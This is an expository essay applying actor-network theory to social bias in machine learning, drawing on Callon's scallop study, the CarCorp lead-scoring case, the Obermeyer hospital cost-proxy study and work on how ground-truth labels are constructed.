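# Actor-network theory and social bias in AI development

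## Actor-network theory and the meanings of bias

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach in the sociology of science and technology. It explains an outcome, such as an accepted scientific fact or a working machine, by tracing the ties among the people and things that produce it and asking why those ties hold or break. The sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed it in the 1980s. They define an actor as anything, human or not, that affects what others in a network do, and sometimes write "actant" to avoid suggesting that only people qualify. An actor-network is a set of people and things that can act as one while the ties between them hold. It need not look like a network in the everyday sense, and it is unrelated to the neural networks of computer science.

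Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software works out its rules from examples, suits this kind of inquiry. A program that ranks job applicants depends on old personnel records, the managers who once rated their staff, the engineers who chose which records to use, and the recruiters who act on the ranking. If the program ranks women below equally able men, it shows social bias, which is systematic disadvantage to a social group in a system's outputs or effects. An engineer may attribute this bias to the data and a sociologist may attribute it to society, and either may be right. A researcher using ANT holds off from both explanations and traces the connections among the people, the records and the program.

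### Where the approach came from

In the late 1970s some sociologists began to watch scientists at work. Latour and Steve Woolgar spent time at the Salk Institute in California and published *Laboratory Life* (1979), subtitled "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts". They dropped the word "social" from the subtitle in 1986 because they thought sociologists of science had applied it so widely that it no longer meant anything (Lezaun, 2017, *Actor-Network Theory*).

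The disagreement behind that small change was about what counts as an explanation. David Bloor, a leading figure in the sociology of scientific knowledge, had asked his colleagues to explain true and false beliefs by the same sorts of cause. They could not say that the winners of a dispute won because they were right and the losers lost because of their prejudices. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) accepted this principle but thought it one-sided. Sociologists would withhold judgement about solar neutrinos, then explain how the dispute over them ended by citing class interests or professional norms, even though sociologists themselves disagree about whether classes or norms explain anything. Interests also shift during a controversy. Callon asks who could have said what the carmaker Renault really wanted when the French electricity company EDF announced that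 electric cars were on their way. If Renault was still working that out, its interests cannot be the fixed cause of what happened next.

Callon's alternative was first called the "sociology of translation". He took the word "translation" from the philosopher Michel Serres, who held that every act of communication both transmits a signal and distorts it. The term "actant" came from the literary semiotics of A. J. Greimas. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) dates the approach to an essay that he and Callon published in 1981. The present name came later and rather casually. In *Topology and the Naming of Complexity*, Law (1997) remembers Callon asking how to translate *acteur réseau* into English, and answering that "actor-network" would be fine.

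### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Most introductions to ANT go back to Callon's 1986 study of scallops in Brittany. During the 1970s, starfish, a run of hard winters and year-round dredging nearly wiped out the scallop stock at Brest. Catches at St Brieuc were falling too. At a conference in Brest in 1972, scientists and fishermen's representatives discussed what to do. Three researchers from CNEXO, the French state centre for ocean research, had seen growers cultivate scallops in Japan. The larvae attached themselves to collectors hanging in the sea, grew there out of reach of predators, and then spent two or three years on the sea floor before harvest. Nobody knew whether larvae of the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would attach themselves to anything, and the fishermen had only ever seen adult scallops.

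Callon follows the three researchers as they try to build an alliance around this question. He uses "translation" to mean the work by which one actor redefines others' aims and roles so that they act together, changing what is carried along the way. He divides translation into four moments and warns that they overlap in practice.

It starts with problematisation, in which an actor defines a problem so that solving it requires that actor. In their papers, the researchers asked whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, and they described everyone else in relation to that question. They described the fishermen as ruining themselves through short-term greed but still caring about their long-term income. Scientific colleagues were described as knowing nothing about the species but wanting to learn, and the scallops as animals that would multiply if they had shelter. If these descriptions are right, each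 party needs an answer to the anchorage question and therefore needs the researchers' programme. On paper, though not yet in practice, the question was what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, meaning a question, tool or place that every actor must go through to get what it wants.

Interessement means locking other actors into the roles proposed for them. Callon derives the term from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between, because it involves placing something between an ally and whatever else might claim it. For the larvae, this was a towline carrying fine-meshed bags, each containing a support for them to settle on. The mesh let water through but kept the young scallops in and starfish out. For the humans, the researchers used conversation and documents. They showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the falling stock, told them about the Japanese results, and reminded scientific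 colleagues of the gap in the literature.

If interessement works, the others take up their roles, which Callon calls enrolment. The larvae were hard to enrol. Four of the six towlines worked properly for a while. Larvae settled best within five metres of the sea floor in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest. They came loose when anything disturbed the lines. Collectors made of straw, broom or vegetable horsehair slowed their growth because water could not circulate. The researchers adjusted their equipment to these conditions. Their colleagues would accept the number of anchored larvae as sufficient provided that the researchers acknowledged earlier work predicting anchorage. The fishermen's representatives asked for nothing and agreed in advance to whatever the specialists concluded.

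Mobilisation is the moment when a few come to stand for many. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates for the fishermen, and the handful of scientists who came to conferences for the discipline. Callon compares counting larvae to counting ballots, since both counts are used to authorise a spokesperson. The researchers turned larvae into numbers and numbers into tables and curves, which are much easier to transport than scallops. Three people could then speak for the bay at the Oceanographic Centre in Brest in November 1974.

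In the following years the researchers put out their collectors and found them empty. They blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen took the scallops from the one good season out of a protected area on the sea floor, although the fishermen's own delegates had backed the plan. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations paying for the work grew sceptical. Later writers describe the ending differently. In *Toward an Analytical and Methodological Understanding of Actor-Network Theory*, Jackson (2015) writes that the network collapsed, while Lezaun summarises the story as an eventual success for the researchers. Callon's account falls between the two, ending with the researchers redesigning the collectors and setting out to educate the fishermen.

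In both failures, somebody spoke for a population based on a small sample, and the population then behaved differently from the sample. Anyone who trains software on a few thousand records and then uses it on millions of people runs the same risk, which is one reason why writers on technology keep returning to a story about shellfish.

### Generalised symmetry, and a method more than a theory

Callon writes of "negotiating" with larvae and calls scallops "dissidents", the same words he uses for the fishermen. He is following the rule of generalised symmetry, which is to describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms, without deciding beforehand which of them explains the outcome. Callon extends to people and things the even-handedness that Bloor had asked for between true and false beliefs. He adds two related rules. The observer takes no side in the actors' arguments about society, just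 as he takes none in their arguments about nature, and he draws no boundary between natural and social events before the study begins.

Scallops and machines can be actors in this sense without having intentions. In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, Law (1992) describes a lecturer who faces rows of students and uses an overhead projector. The projector helps shape the relation between them by amplifying what the lecturer says and giving the students little chance to answer back. Law also insists that treating people and objects alike is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", and that it takes away nobody's rights. For Law, researchers have to find out in each case whether people shape a machine or the machine shapes them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 that such a study has to rely on the scientists for an account of what the things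 do.

A researcher who applies the rule to the program that ranks job applicants includes a table of old ratings and a prejudiced manager in the same description, then investigates what each contributed. The researcher may find that the manager left years ago but the table is still in use.

Callon's version has a weakness that matters for the study of bias. He starts from the three researchers and, as he admits, includes only actors they themselves invoked, so his account leaves out anyone they overlooked. The people harmed by a biased system are often those its makers never thought about, and an analyst who follows only the makers will miss them too.

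Latour came to think that even the name was too ambitious, and in 1999 he objected to all three of its words and to the hyphen. "Network" had once suggested a series of transformations, but after the World Wide Web arrived, people took it to mean that information travels unchanged, the opposite of what he had meant. He objected to "theory" because ANT had always been "a very crude method to learn from the actors". Its few bland terms, such as association and alliance, were meant to stop sociologists from replacing the actors' own account of their world with a sociological one.

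Latour (2005), in *Reassembling the Social*, made the point in a comic dialogue. A doctoral student with a pile of data on a company asks a professor for a framework, and the professor refuses to supply one. The professor concedes that ANT is a theory, but one "about how to study things", not about what those things are made of. The student protests that colleagues explain their cases by "IBM corporate culture" or "market pressure". The professor replies that either such an explanation names a further actor that made a difference, in which case the description was incomplete and should include that actor, or it makes no difference to the case and adds nothing.

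"Society is sexist" is an explanation of this sort. It may well be true, but it applies equally to a firm whose software treats women fairly and a firm whose software does not, so it cannot explain the difference between them. An analyst using Latour's method looks for where sexism entered the system, asking whose ratings introduced it, which column of the data held them, and who suggested using them. However, a good description of one system does not show how common its faults are elsewhere, and estimating that requires statistics.

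### How a machine-learning system is made

Somebody first decides what the software should predict, for example which applicants will do well in a job. Suresh and Guttag (2019), computer scientists who do not use ANT, lay out the steps that follow in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. The developers collect data about some population or, very often, take over an existing dataset. It contains features, the recorded facts about each case, such as years of experience, and labels, the answers that the model should learn to give, such as a manager's rating. Labels that count as the correct answers are known as ground truth. The developers then divide the data into three parts. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels in the first part. The developers use the second part to compare versions of the model, and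 hold back the third to test the finished model on cases that were not used to make it. If the model produces a probability, someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a yes. Once deployed, the system is applied to people who may differ from those in the data, and its decisions change the world from which the next dataset will come. Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose systems first train a model on an enormous body of text and then adapt it, for instance by training it further on people's judgements of its answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

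Similar biases can arise at different steps of a model's development. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's because its data include too few women. She adds photographs of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A co-worker has a model that predicts which candidates are suitable for a job, and it seldom picks women. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the model learns from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the added ratings reflect the same judgement. The ratings are a proxy for ability, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that is wanted. "Biased data" is a poor diagnosis because it fits both problems and would lead both engineers to try the same remedy.

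### Bias that a learner needs, and bias against people

In machine learning, "bias" also has a technical sense unrelated to social groups. Inductive bias means the assumptions that any learning system needs to generalise beyond its examples. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the examples. He argued that a learner with no such basis can only look up the examples it already has. Gordon and desJardins later quoted and broadened his definition.

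Suppose a hiring program is told whether each applicant has a degree, previous experience and a reference. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule marks each kind "hire" or "reject", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the program is given the right answer for six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit, because each of the two remaining kinds could be marked either way. For each remaining kind, two of the four rules give "hire" and two give "reject".

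Adding more examples does not break the tie for any kind of applicant that is still not among them. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ kinds of applicant and 2^(2ⁿ) rules. After examples of *m* different kinds, 2^(2ⁿ − *m*) rules remain, and they split exactly in half on every kind not among the examples. Breaking the tie requires something besides the examples, such as knowledge of the subject or a preference for simple rules. Suppose the program favours rules that depend on a single fact, and the six known answers all match previous experience. Then only one single-fact rule fits, and it decides the two open cases.

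So "all learning requires bias" is true of inductive bias, but it does not justify a system that marks women down. Inductive bias can still contribute to social bias. A preference for simple rules does not refer to sex, but a rule that relies on experience will rank women lower if employers have long kept them out of the jobs where people gain it. Suresh and Guttag describe a related problem in medicine, where patients of different genders with similar underlying conditions can show different symptoms. A single model used for all patients can then fail some of them.

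Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, calling a sample biased when it does not match the population it came from. A model trained on an unbiased sample can still serve a minority badly. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a representative sample contains few of its members, and Suresh and Guttag expect the model to be less reliable for them. Accurate results may also be socially biased. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned women 5 per cent of the time would have been accurate for those companies but might still have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Calling an outcome socially biased is partly a judgement about what the outcome ought to be, and that judgement cannot be derived from measuring the data.

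*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) gives the best-known classification of social bias in software, which predates most of the systems people now apply it to. It distinguishes three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, and exists before the software is written. The ratings in the hiring example would belong here if the people who gave them undervalued women. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. If a screen has room for ten names and the program lists applicants alphabetically, applicants whose names come late in the alphabet are at a disadvantage even though nobody is prejudiced against them. Emergent bias arises when a system is used with people or for purposes that its designers did not have in mind.

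These categories help in deciding where to look first, but a real case can fit more than one. Suresh and Guttag mention data that represent Boston well and Indianapolis badly. They classify this as a fault of representation in the data, one of six sources of harm in their scheme. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme it could equally be emergent bias, since the data did no harm until somebody used them in Indianapolis. One source of bias can also feed another. In hiring, managers' old prejudices enter the labels, a threshold turns a slightly lower score into a rejection, and recruiters stop reading the applications that fall below it. The women whom the system rejects never get the chance to do the job well, so next year's data contain no evidence against the managers' ratings. Calling this bias "preexisting" would correctly identify where it began but leave out most of what somebody would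 have to change.

Law notes that relations last longer when people build them into lasting materials such as texts and buildings, but that prison walls hold prisoners only while there are also guards. A skewed dataset likewise goes on doing damage only while engineers reuse it, managers accept the scores, and nobody with the power to object can see how the scores came about. Any of these conditions may be easier to change than the original prejudice. Researchers using ANT would therefore ask both which ties produced a biased outcome and which keep it in place.

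## How a social problem becomes a prediction task

Machine-learning projects start from an organisation's aim, which is rarely something that software can predict directly. A hospital may want to help its sickest patients, for example, or an employer may want good sales staff. Before anyone can train a model, somebody has to choose a target variable, the quantity that the model will learn to predict and whose recorded values will serve as labels. The employer might choose sales figures because the company already records them, unlike qualities such as charm. Data scientists call this step problem formulation, and it turns a debatable aim into a column of data.

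In ANT terms this is problematisation. An employer who makes sales the target defines everybody else's role by it, much as the researchers in Callon's study did with their question about scallop larvae. Applicants now matter for what they would probably sell, the accounts department supplies past sales figures, and the engineers try to bring predictions closer to those figures.

The target can then become an obligatory passage point for everyone who joins later. Engineers keep whichever features help to predict it, and testers compare the model's outputs with the target's recorded values. An auditor checking whether the model works equally well for women and men may well judge it against the same values. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of arrests, which developers of policing software often use as a proxy for crime even though arrest records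 are racially skewed. If those records supply both the training and test data, the test results can look excellent, because they measure how well the model predicts arrests rather than crime. Even with accurate records, a target can put a group at a disadvantage if the quality it measures is unevenly spread across groups, or if the available data predict it less well for some people than for others.

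### A car-loan company looks for good leads

Passi and Barocas, information scientists who draw on the history and sociology of science, describe problem formulation as "translation" but do not use ANT. In 2017 they did six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. They report on a project involving a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collects the details of people who need a car loan but have a poor or short credit history. It sells these "leads" to car dealers.

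CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve lead quality so that dealers would keep paying for leads. Colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They could all agree that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to a person the dealer can finance. Since dealers have different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

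Matching required records of past approvals, and CarCorp had few. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to report what they did with them. The data scientists said matching was impossible without more data, so the two teams looked for something they could use in the data CarCorp already had. The company had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and these helped to predict who could get a loan. The business team wondered whether a model could predict the scores of the rest.

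US law kept CarCorp from obtaining exact credit scores without each person's consent. It had only score ranges, which differed between suppliers, so one supplier's 476–525 might overlap with another's 451–500. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. The business analysts therefore simplified the model's task to sorting people into those above 500 and those below, and a "good lead" came to mean someone with a score above 500.

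This target failed too. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, on either side of the cutoff, and the data scientist's best models predicted which side they were on only slightly better than chance. Adding free tax data by postcode made no difference. A credit bureau sold richer data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help until the company bought it, and the company decided not to. Two months later, the company halted the project.

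Several people and a statute shaped the definition of quality as a score over 500, which no one person chose. The manager supplied the aim, and the dealers did not share their decisions. The statute limited the scores to ranges, the analysts contributed the threshold, and the data scientist needed classes that a model could tell apart. A researcher using ANT would include the statute and the overlapping ranges in the description alongside the people, because the target would probably have been different without them. By the end, the target even shaped how one analyst explained the failure. The analyst blamed the difficulty of distinguishing one kind of bad credit from another and no longer talked about what dealers wanted from a lead.

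The choice between the two targets would also have affected borrowers. Passi and Barocas argue that matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but would have repeated the dealers' past preferences. People below the 500 line might never have reached any dealer, even one who had lent to such people before. But the line might also have led dealers to consider applicants unlike those they had financed in the past. Which target is fairer depends on whether widening access to loans or correcting dealers' prejudices matters more. The team did not explicitly debate either goal. The system never ran, so these effects are forecasts by Passi and Barocas, and nobody measured any harm.

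CarCorp is a single case, which Passi and Barocas picked because formulation was unusually visible there, but later interviews suggest that the pattern is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in education and health care how they had arrived at their targets. They interpret the answers through the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's idea of bricolage, making do with whatever is at hand. One interviewee set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function because it was closely related to the measurements already in the data. Another built a model of pupils' "engagement" from several outcomes, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee found it easier to defend a single outcome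 regarded as "hard data".

The interviewees were flexible about validity (whether the target measured what they cared about) but much stricter about predictive performance. One would go ahead only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because a single number can express performance, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. If they are right, a target that is easy to predict has an advantage over one closer to the original aim. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so it cannot show how often that happens.

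### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a flawed prediction target comes from American hospitals. Many of them run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a statistical study that does not use ANT, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The developers had excluded race from the data. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

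In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one costs 8,000 dollars a year and the other, who has less access to care, costs 5,000. The programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is over 7,000. Even if a model predicts both costs exactly, the programme admits only the first patient.

Suppose further that costs rise in proportion to illness, and that both patients have 10 points of illness. The first costs 800 dollars per point and would cross the 7,000 line at 8.75 points. The second costs 500 dollars per point and would cross it at 14 points, so the second patient has to be 60 per cent sicker to get the same help. This ratio is the same for any threshold *T*, since (*T*/500) ÷ (*T*/800) = 1.6. Predicting costs more accurately does not fix the problem either. A cruder model with no information about access might predict 6,500 for both patients, and would at least treat them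 alike.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

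Yet the scores predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At a given score, average cost was roughly the same for both groups, but Black patients had a higher average burden of illness. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on several possible reasons, including poverty, transport, work and child care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. They did not establish how much each contributes.

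To estimate how the gap affected Black patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses already on record, whereas a working model has to predict them, so the higher figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new model would achieve.

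For a more practical test, they trained three models of their own, changing only the target, and tried them on patients held back from training. The table gives the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
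| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, but the models' ability to find expensive or ill patients changed much less, which made the fault easy to miss. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda for fairness in machine learning, describes testing a proposed target by checking whether it predicts related outcomes. Total cost would have done fairly well on this test, because sicker people cost more on average. Only comparing racial groups at the same score reveals the problem.

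Doctors did not correct for it either. The hospital also referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of those who eventually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent. Although the doctors had the patients' records, enrolment still depended largely on the prediction target.

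### After the study

Before publishing, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the data, the features and the training process but replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build better health measures into a future version.

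The company was less accommodating in public. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software as Impact Pro. They called on the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was correct, but UnitedHealth was judging the product by how well it predicted cost, the target in dispute.

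A later federal regulation, issued in 2024, bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also requires health providers to look for tools with input variables that measure race, sex, age or disability. HHS, the US health department, likewise describes the duty to identify and reduce risks as applying to tools that use such inputs. The algorithm in the 2019 study excluded race, so it would seem to escape that duty, although the general ban would still apply. The duty concerns a tool's input variables, but the bias in that algorithm came from its target. A federal court struck out parts of the regulation in October 2025, but HHS (2026) explained that the ruling concerned gender identity.

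Researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool, AEquity, that compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets and could identify the least biased from a sample of 1,024 patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a "proxy audit" before deployment, in which the developer and the hospital ask what a target measures and for whom. Such an audit could have exposed the problem with using cost as a target before any patient received a score, by linking claims to clinical records.

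Better methods for choosing a prediction target exist, but that does not show whether hospitals use them or how many of the scores now in use still predict cost. In the November 2026 viewpoint article *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist argues that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing.

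### A bad proxy, or an alliance behind it

A simpler explanation of the hospital case is that the developers picked a bad proxy and should have picked a better one. Much of the evidence supports this. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault, measured it and greatly reduced it by changing the target, without asking who had wanted cost as the target. They concluded that such biases "are fixable".

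The simpler account does not explain why so many developers made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Insurers' claims files already contained cost data. The Star Tribune, citing the researchers' study materials, reports that hospitals had begun to use such software to handle contracts under which they share the financial risk of treating patients. These hospitals have their own reasons to want to know which patients will be expensive. A researcher using ANT would treat the actuaries' accuracy measure, the claims files and the contracts as allies of the cost target, since each gives somebody a reason to keep it.

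Telling developers about the better target, as the simpler account would advise, may therefore not be enough. The table suggests that if one company switched to chronic conditions on its own, its top group would account for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5, and its product would look worse in a comparison like the actuaries'. Buyers and the people who decide how products are compared would have to change too. Runquist reaches a similar conclusion without ANT, and offers an audit checklist and model contract clauses to the leaders who decide which tools a health system buys.

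The alliance may be weaker than this suggests. The manufacturer was willing to experiment with another target once outsiders showed it the results, which suggests it was not firmly committed to predicting cost. The index still included cost, and the researchers do not explain why, though there may have been a good statistical reason. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have also built algorithms that predict cost. This counts against any explanation based on one company's commercial interests, and suggests that the ready supply of claims data may matter more than the contracts. Comparing the scores used by hospitals with and without risk-sharing contracts could test this.

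The simpler account, in which the team chose a bad proxy, explains less at CarCorp. Calling a proxy bad implies that there is something it should have measured. Health is hard to measure, but patients are more or less ill whatever the software predicts. "Lead quality" did not exist apart from the company's attempts to define it, so the team had no correct target. Explaining how the team moved from one definition to the next requires tracing the roles of the dealers, the statute and the score ranges.

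But tracing an alliance sometimes adds nothing. The data scientist who replaced heart disease with kidney function wanted to demonstrate a new prediction method and could change the target freely, so convenience fully explains the choice of proxy. The alliance behind the cost target also cannot explain why equally ill Black patients cost less than white patients. In a country where everyone had the same access to care, the same insurers and actuaries might have chosen the same target without producing a racial gap. Researchers need evidence about transport, trust and treatment to explain the gap, and statistics like those of Obermeyer and colleagues to measure it.

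## How data, labels and features are made

Once a team has chosen a target, someone has to supply the examples the model will learn from. Suppose a company wants software that hides hateful comments on its website. The software works on numbers, but a comment begins as something one person wrote to others on a particular day. Several people and programs help turn the comment into numbers.

Latour distinguished intermediaries, which pass things on unchanged, from mediators, which change what passes through them. Phrases such as "data collection" suggest a chain of intermediaries. The table traces an invented comment, a joke about an ethnic group's stinginess, through a chain in which every link is a mediator.

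| Step | Kept | Dropped | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The text and the time of posting | The earlier exchange, and everyone who does not use the site | A remark to somebody becomes one item among thousands |
| Cleaning | Words that the program recognises | Emoji, slang, unusual spellings | Several spellings become one word |
| Labelling | One of the permitted categories | The labeller's doubts and reasons | A judgement becomes "hateful" or "harmless" |
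| Combining labels | The most common answer | Who disagreed, and why | Several opinions become one correct answer |
| Making features | Whatever the chosen numbers can express | Everything else about the comment | A joke becomes a position among other comments |

Some of these losses occur before anyone has judged the comment. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) use theories of classification, not ANT. They note that research on Facebook data divides society into users and non-users and then describes only the users. On data cleaning, they cite Walford's work on environmental sensors in the Brazilian rain forest, where readings outside a permitted range do not enter the database. This removes faulty readings, but also readings of any real event extreme enough to look like a fault.

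Labels lose information too. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a 1981 dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and that researchers still use to test learning algorithms. Its makers counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which ones these were. This is a sensible precaution for someone deciding what to eat, but it leaves an unknown number of errors for a researcher who wants to know which features go with poison.

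### Ground-truthing

Florian Jaton, a sociologist of science who draws on Latour, has studied how computer scientists produce the labels that count as correct. He spent 30 months working with AI teams (*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows a group of scientists designing an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of an image that stand out to a viewer. The scientists defined the problem themselves by criticising existing methods, reading philosophy and cognitive science, and imagining industrial uses for a better algorithm. They wanted one that would handle complex photographs, in which more than one thing stands out.

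The group's new problem needed new correct answers, so the group also had to establish its own reference dataset. According to Bechmann and Bowker, who retell the case, the group's work was rejected because the new algorithm did worse than finely tuned rivals on pictures with a single object in focus. The older kind of test was an obligatory passage point. The scientists could define a different problem, but to be taken seriously they also had to do well on the one they had criticised.

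Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, uses "ground-truthing" for all the practical work of establishing that an algorithm's results are correct. He divides this work into three dimensions: problematisation, databasing and labelling. Problematisation, a term he uses more narrowly than Callon does, means defining a problem that a computer can solve. The company with the website might decide that its problem is hateful wording, which software can look for in a single comment, and leave aside harassment that builds up through many polite comments aimed at one person. Databasing covers collecting, organising and cleaning the data. Labelling covers defining the categories, finding and paying people to apply them, and refining the results.

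One of his examples of labelling is WIDER FACE, a public dataset of 32,203 photographs for training software to detect faces. One person drew a rectangle around each face, and two others checked it. The dataset then represents each face as four numbers, which give the rectangle's horizontal and vertical position, width and height but don't identify the person.

Teams do not always work through the three dimensions in this order. Some define a problem and then look for data and labels. Others find out what labelling they can afford and shape the problem to fit, so the price of labels partly determines what their software is for.

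Jaton argues that "a bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron", building on Mitchell's case for inductive bias. A learning algorithm needs outside guidance on what to find. In most machine learning, this guidance comes from a ground truth, which particular people made and could have made differently. Jaton calls these outside sources of guidance biases, so an algorithm without any bias would have nothing to learn from.

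The argument uses Mitchell's term too broadly. The term covers the assumptions that let a learner generalize beyond its examples, while a ground truth supplies the examples themselves. Jaton's conclusion still holds, because people have to provide both the assumptions and the examples. But it establishes only that the company needs some labels for its comments, which is no reason to accept labels that mark insults to one group as harmless.

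Jaton opens the same article with search engines that marginalise women, the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and recommendation systems that favour racist and misogynist content. He writes that such biases "must be fiercely criticized and combated", but he worries that computer scientists who use "bias" in Mitchell's sense may dismiss a demand for unbiased algorithms as a sign that the critic does not understand the subject. A critic who identifies the label and the people who chose it is harder to dismiss. The article is theoretical and does not test whether computer scientists react this way.

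To make such choices visible, Jaton proposes that teams record each time they stopped to consider an alternative, and plot the counts along the three dimensions. He takes from the philosopher William James the idea that morality lies in exploring such hesitations, so a larger plot would indicate a more moral project. But a team could produce a large plot and still keep the labels it started with. Jaton accepts that the plot is worth little unless someone reads the records behind it.

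### Fourteen kinds of ground, or five

Categories can be open to dispute even when they don't describe people. Högberg and colleagues, who build on Jaton's work without mentioning ANT, describe researchers who trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. The model was right 74 per cent of the time. The researchers then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92 per cent of the time.

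Merging classes can never lower the accuracy of a given set of answers, because correct answers stay correct and confusing two kinds of sand no longer counts as an error once both are labelled "sand". The second model's higher accuracy therefore does not show that it was better at recognising terrain. The researchers wanted to help choose landing sites for a rover. If one kind of sand would trap the rover's wheels and the other would not, the model with 74 per cent accuracy might be safer to use. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which ground truth is right without knowing what it will be used for.

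In their view, "ground truth" now works as a black box, an arrangement so settled that people attend only to its inputs and outputs. Few people who cite an accuracy figure, for example, ask who defined the classes. They call for "situated reliability", meaning that a claim about a model's reliability should include the setting in which it holds. They also want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results.

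Högberg and colleagues argue that every step in making a reference dataset had alternatives, which would have led to a different dataset. This is their answer to one of four alternative views, that reference datasets are simply the best available record of natural facts. The argument holds even for direct measurement. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if earlier images showed the same spot without it, so it left out recent craters in places with no earlier image. The argument refutes the idea that there is only one possible ground truth, but it doesn't establish how much the alternatives differ in quality. Some are plainly worse, since a rectangle around a lamp post is a mistake in any dataset of faces.

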